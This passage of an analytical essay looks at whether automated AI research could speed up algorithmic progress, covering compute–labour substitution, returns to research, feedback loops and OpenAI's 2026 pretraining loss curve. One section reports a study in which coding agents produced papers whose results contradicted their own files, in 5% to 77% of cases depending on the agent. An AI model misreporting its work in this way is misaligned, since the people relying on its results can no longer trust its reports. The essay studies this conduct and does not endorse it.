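$$R=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

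Here *γ* is the weight on compute, and *σ* is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimises costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by *σ*%. The inputs are substitutes when *σ* is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, where the scarcer input limits the total.

Suppose both inputs start at 1 with equal weights, so output is also 1. Labour then rises tenfold while compute stays fixed.

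If the inputs are close substitutes, with *σ* = 2.58, the lab gets 4.6 times as much research from ten times the labour. The exponent on each input is 0.612. Ten to that power is 4.1, the average of 4.1 and 1 is 2.55, and raising 2.55 to the power 1/0.612 gives 4.6.

If the inputs are strong complements, with *σ* = 0.2, the exponent is −4. Ten to the power −4 is 0.0001, the average of that and 1 is 0.50005, and raising that average to the power −1/4 gives 1.19. The lab gets 19% more research, and even unlimited labour would give it no more than that.

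A single autoresearch loop is close to the second case. Each trial occupies the GPU for five minutes no matter how fast the agent thinks. Ten agents sharing that GPU still complete 12 trials an hour, so the extra agents help only if they improve the trials.

### Whether compute will limit research

People who run experiments tend to expect a compute bottleneck. Five researchers at leading AI companies considered a scenario in which 30 digital copies replaced each employee and every copy thought 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour. They expected experiment compute to hold research back, and thought progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, though they were very unsure. If progress is proportional to research output, and labour and compute have equal weights, a twofold speed-up implies *σ* = 0.5 and a 20-fold speed-up implies *σ* = 0.93. Their estimates therefore imply that labour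 and compute are complements, but much weaker ones than in the second case above.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure *σ* from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. As compute got cheaper relative to researchers, the companies used much more of it per employee. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which means that compute and researchers are close substitutes.

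But frontier models were growing too, so a given amount of compute was enough for fewer experiments near the frontier. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that the inputs can't replace each other at all.

Forecasts in which AI systems do the research and the number of chips stays fixed depend heavily on which of these estimates is right. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if research labor and compute are substitutes, explosive growth is possible when the returns to research are high enough. If they are complements, research output hits a cap. Growth then explodes only if each discovery makes later ones so much easier that a fixed human workforce could have set off the same explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that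 condition fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations and no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year. This fixes the ratio that determines how many frontier experiments a company can run, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so that estimate reflects only changes in headcount.

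The one-third figure comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. An error in the ratio wouldn't bias the estimates if the error were the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

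The second estimate also assumes that researchers don't get better at learning from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of frontier size were reliable, a lab could run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size test. Evidence about which gains hold at larger scale therefore also helps predict how soon compute will run short.

#### A setting where compute was not the limit

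Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, found a different bottleneck. They gave three coding agents 13 computer-science topics and had each agent take every topic from an idea to a finished paper three times. None of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. Each agent had at most one GPU, so the researchers repeated the eight GPU-intensive topics on a more powerful one and ruled out compute as the bottleneck.

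The experiments were the main problem. Some papers reported numbers that didn't match the agent's files, some covered only one model on one small dataset, and some left out parts of the planned experiment. Results contradicted the files in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. Kimi Code also finished fastest, in 4.1 hours compared with 13.0 for Claude Code, and left part of its compute budget unused.

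This is good evidence that competent labour was the scarce input for these agents, which ran on models from early 2026. It doesn't show that compute and labour are substitutes, because with *σ* = 0.2 and a tenth as much labour as compute, multiplying compute by ten has almost no effect on output. The same formula predicts that compute will start to matter once labour improves. The experiments were also small, while the companies' researchers were thinking of tests that can take thousands of GPU-hours.

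The papers also show why output is hard to measure. An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45, compared with 5.42 for human submissions to a leading conference. A forecaster relying on those scores, or on the number of papers, would have concluded that the agents were already as productive as people.

### Whether ideas get harder to find

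Research output still has to turn into better algorithms. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, so that doubling *A* halves the compute needed for a given capability. Whitfill and Wu's model has the form

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta A^{\phi}R^{\lambda}$$

where *θ* is a constant. If *λ* is below 1, researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, so doubling their effort less than doubles the rate of discovery. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this the "stepping-on-toes" effect. When *φ* is below 1, a constant effort brings smaller and smaller percentage gains, which is what economists mean when they say that ideas get harder to find.

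The *return to research effort* combines the two effects:

$$r=\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}=\frac{\text{growth rate of efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}$$

The second equality holds when efficiency grows at a steady rate. Cunningham and colleagues put both growth rates at about threefold a year, so *r* is about 1. At that value, steady progress needs steadily growing effort.

The next table shows how many years each tripling of efficiency takes. It assumes *λ* is 1 and *φ* is 0, which gives *r* = 1. The last two columns use the two cases above, with labour rising tenfold once and then staying constant.

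| Tripling | Effort triples every year | Effort stays constant | Tenfold labour, close substitutes | Tenfold labour, strong complements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Second | 1.0 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Third | 1.0 | 16.4 | 3.6 | 13.8 |

Even with close substitutes, the tenfold workforce stays ahead of the historical pace for only one tripling. A large one-time increase in automated labour therefore looks like a burst of progress followed by a slowdown, and someone observing the burst could easily mistake it for a permanent change.

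The historical evidence for diminishing returns is strong. Cunningham and colleagues cite Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found that industries from agriculture to semiconductors needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a stable rate. They also cite studies of software and AI algorithms, which found that past progress in those fields wouldn't have accelerated without growing inputs.

These figures average over very uneven progress. Progress in the NanoGPT speedrun was also uneven, with Brunborg's record following a long run of small gains. A smooth curve can describe many fields or many years well and still predict poorly what one search will find next.

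### Choosing better experiments

Better judgment about which experiments to run could loosen both limits. It gets more information from each GPU-hour, which helps if compute is scarce, and it raises the share of trials that succeed, which helps if good ideas are rare. With strong complements, tenfold labour raised output only to 1.19. If the same agents also got 2.3 times as much information from each GPU-hour, output would rise to 2.7, because nearly all of that improvement carries through to output when compute is the bottleneck. The interviewed researchers thought AI could probably make experiments much more informative, for example by removing subtle bugs and stopping hopeless runs early.

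*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) is a benchmark that tests one part of this judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored, with confidence, at least two points apart on a five-point scale. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

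Other experienced researchers agreed with the preference an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, and the other 18 models were within the range expected from guessing. Fable 5's score alone is weak evidence of skill. A model that guesses on 92 pairs has a standard error of about 5 points, so the luckiest of 19 guessing models would score about 60%. But luck is a less likely explanation given that Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and that it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

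A modest difference in accuracy can have a large effect when there are many proposals. Suppose one of eight proposals is worth running, and a judge picks a winner by comparing them in pairs over three rounds. If the judge is equally accurate in every comparison involving the good proposal, that proposal wins 46% of the time at 77% accuracy, 22% at 60% and 12.5% with guessing. The human experts would then get about twice as many useful experiments as Fable 5 from the same compute. Real proposals would be harder to judge, since the benchmark left out pairs without a clear preference.

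A more basic limitation of TASTE is that nobody ran the proposed experiments, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might have been right about what would work. The researchers also often disagreed with each other. Before discussion and filtering, other researchers shared a given preference only 53% of the time.

In Sherburn's TasteVal, by contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less experiment compute than the best human expert. That model is newer, and it gets feedback from running experiments, which TASTE doesn't provide. Agents may therefore already be good at choosing the next experiment within a project but still poor at choosing the project. A search over training code mostly requires choosing the next experiment well.

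### How strong the feedback is

So far, labour has been an outside input. If better algorithms produce better models and those models do more research, part of the labour comes from the search itself. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this loop to accelerate without any growth in people or chips:

$$r\times\varepsilon_{R}\times\varepsilon_{C}>1$$

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. *ε<sub>C</sub>* is the number of ECI points gained per unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency. They put it at 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points. *ε<sub>R</sub>* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. With *r* = 1, *ε<sub>R</sub>* has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

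Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up to estimate that a point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. The product is then about 0.585. In the model's long run, feedback of that strength multiplies growth from outside inputs by 1/(1 − 0.585), or about 2.4, but it can't sustain an acceleration on its own. Cunningham and colleagues also think the 9% has been rising.

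This conclusion is very sensitive to how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for pre-training at small scale, to 10-fold a year, for pre-training and later stages together. If efficiency grows tenfold while effort still triples, *r* is 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%, so the current 9% would already be enough. If efficiency triples while effort grows fivefold, *r* is 0.68 and the threshold rises to 23%.

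Another of their methods gives a much lower figure for *ε<sub>R</sub>*. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI models by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3, which reflects how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. To reach 15% this way, labs would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI models, and even 9% would require 30% to 60%. Cunningham and colleagues think the actual share is probably still low. Either the engineers overstate their speed-up or this method leaves out much of what better models contribute.

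#### Why the layer matters for a forecast

A search that improves only one part of training can produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training has two necessary processes that each take half of the compute, and agents can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and even making it infinitely efficient would only raise the overall gain to a factor of 2.

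Some parts also have limited room to improve. If GPU programs already use half of the hardware's capacity, better programming can at most double their speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a trained model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in architecture design. If so, early results from automated search will overstate how long the gains can continue, because they come from the parts that are easiest to check.

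### OpenAI's loss curve

Until recently, public forecasts had to rely on small experiments and finished models. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published loss figures for the company's base models, which have finished pre-training but not the later stages. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase.

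Log-perplexity (the loss) fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as evidence against the common view that pre-training had run out of improvements.

Over a short stretch of the usual scaling curve, loss falls roughly in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency). A slope 7.1 times as steep therefore requires raising the yearly growth factor to the power 7.1. If effective compute had been growing 1.5-fold a year, it would now have to grow 18-fold. If it had been growing threefold, it would have to grow about 2,400-fold, which isn't credible. So the slow rate before 2026 probably reflects unusually slow growth in OpenAI's pre-training, and much of the sevenfold change may come from that low starting rate.

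#### Explanations for the break

In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) offers one such explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A lab that fixed its pre-training problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then used its accumulated hardware would produce a sharp break even without automated search. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

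The hardware explanation fits the earlier part of the curve well. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. But this explanation doesn't rule out a contribution from agents, because a lab can catch up on hardware and automate its research in the same months.

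METR has proposed an explanation for why the ECI and another capability measure, MCI, don't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), its researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that benefits greatly from writing out its reasoning can score well on benchmarks despite a mediocre loss, so a later model could have a much better loss without an equally large jump in its scores. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its usual reports.

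The break could also be partly a measurement problem. OpenAI says the held-out set is small. OpenAI also changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for the effect of token length on loss per token. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, and a tokenizer change in 2024 can't easily explain a break in 2026.

#### What the loss leaves out

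Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But loss doesn't include reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

The omission is large. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those scores are in ECI points, pre-training loss misses a difference worth about a 30-fold increase in effective compute, by Cunningham and colleagues' figure.

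Pachocki had suggested that labs agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they can monitor their models well enough. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic objected, among other things, that labs under such a limit would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the wait to find better training methods. The second objection also matters for forecasting, because a search can keep accumulating improvements while the published loss stays flat, and they would then all appear at once in the next large model.

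Capability scores have the opposite problem. The ECI trend became about twice as steep for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's in late 2025. Many people attributed Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist asks why it shouldn't have the same cause as OpenAI's, which came when labs began large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning. Agents were too weak to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so a similar one at Anthropic a year later isn't strong evidence that agents caused it.

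#### An avalanche in 2027?

Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring a rapid series of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. The case for this is that the same models that made the mathematical discoveries can also write training code, and that each improvement in pre-training produces a stronger model for the next round of research.

The comparison with mathematics is limited because testing a change to pre-training means training models, and the final tests have to be large. Checking a proof takes little compute, so thousands of agents can work on a problem without waiting for experiments. If labour and compute are strong complements, most of the extra ideas agents produce for pre-training would have to wait for compute. Agents' record on new training methods is also much thinner than their record in mathematics, as InnovationEval showed. An avalanche in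 2027 is possible on this evidence, but the loss curve doesn't make it the default forecast.

### Why one curve can't identify the cause

Effective compute is the product of several factors, and the loss depends only on that product. The table shows two invented histories in which effective compute grows 18-fold in a year.

| | More training compute | Better data | Changes found by people | Changes found by agents | Total |
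|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching up on hardware | 6 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Automated search | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 18 |

Both produce the same loss but lead to very different forecasts. In the first, growth slows once the lab has used its spare hardware, while in the second it continues for as long as the agents keep finding improvements.

The gain in the last column could come from better settings, new architectures, new learning rules or faster GPU programs. A fourfold gain from settings would lead to the same loss as one from new learning rules, but it would probably be hard to repeat, while the gain from learning rules would suggest that a large part of the search space is still unexplored.

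Separating the factors takes controlled training runs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of yearly recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models, including architecture, optimizer and settings, made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, better data accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement.

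If the same holds at labs, a search that can't change the data, like autoresearch, can't use the larger source of progress. Patel and Han are cautious about extending the result to frontier models, which have more capacity and may need less careful filtering. They also think the main value of model research was in making very large training runs possible, which a comparison between small models can't measure. Many past improvements in data look like something agents could find by trial and error, since a lab can test a filter by training a model on its output.

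### What labs could measure

The most useful number would be the efficiency gain at fixed compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies instead compare the compute used by each year's best model with the compute the old algorithms would have needed to match it. In his illustrative example, the new model uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations and the old algorithms would need 10²⁶, a 3.3-fold gain. But the new model also used three times as much compute as the old one, and some algorithms help more at larger scale, so the gain at fixed compute may be smaller.

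Davidson therefore proposes training the new algorithms with the previous year's compute as well. In the example, the gain then falls to 2.5-fold, which lowers the estimate of *r* by about a quarter. He expects the real correction to be small, because companies probably measure progress every few months, but only the companies can check this.

Estimating *r* also requires knowing how fast research effort has grown, which depends on spending on staff, experiments and running AI models for research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, we can't tell whether it rose from, say, 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

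To learn whether compute and labour are substitutes, a lab would have to vary them a lot. With equal weights, 10% more labour raises output by 5.0% if the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, is 2.58 and by 4.4% if it is 0.2, a difference too small to detect. Doubling labour raises output by 47% in the first case and 17% in the second. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning different amounts of labour and compute to teams, with AI labour as a less expensive stand-in for people. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. This survey would cost almost nothing but would only collect opinions.

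None of these measurements would show what automated search contributes. To measure that, a lab would need to record every change adopted in its main training recipe, along with the compute it saves after retuning at large scale, the layer it belongs to, and whether a person or an agent proposed it. The record should also include failed trials and their GPU-hours, to show whether each new gain takes more compute to find. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how much its researchers use agents and how that compares with labour costs. Its measures of output are lines of code changed, experiments and the ECI, none of which shows where an improvement came from.

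Suppose such a record showed that efficiency tripled in a year and that agents' changes made up a fifth of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Without those changes, efficiency would still have grown about 2.4-fold, or more if people had found some of them anyway. If the agents' share came entirely from settings and GPU programs, a forecaster would have reason to expect that share to shrink. If a growing part of it came from architectures and learning rules, and the GPU-hours needed for each gain weren't rising, that would be direct evidence that the search could keep speeding up progress.
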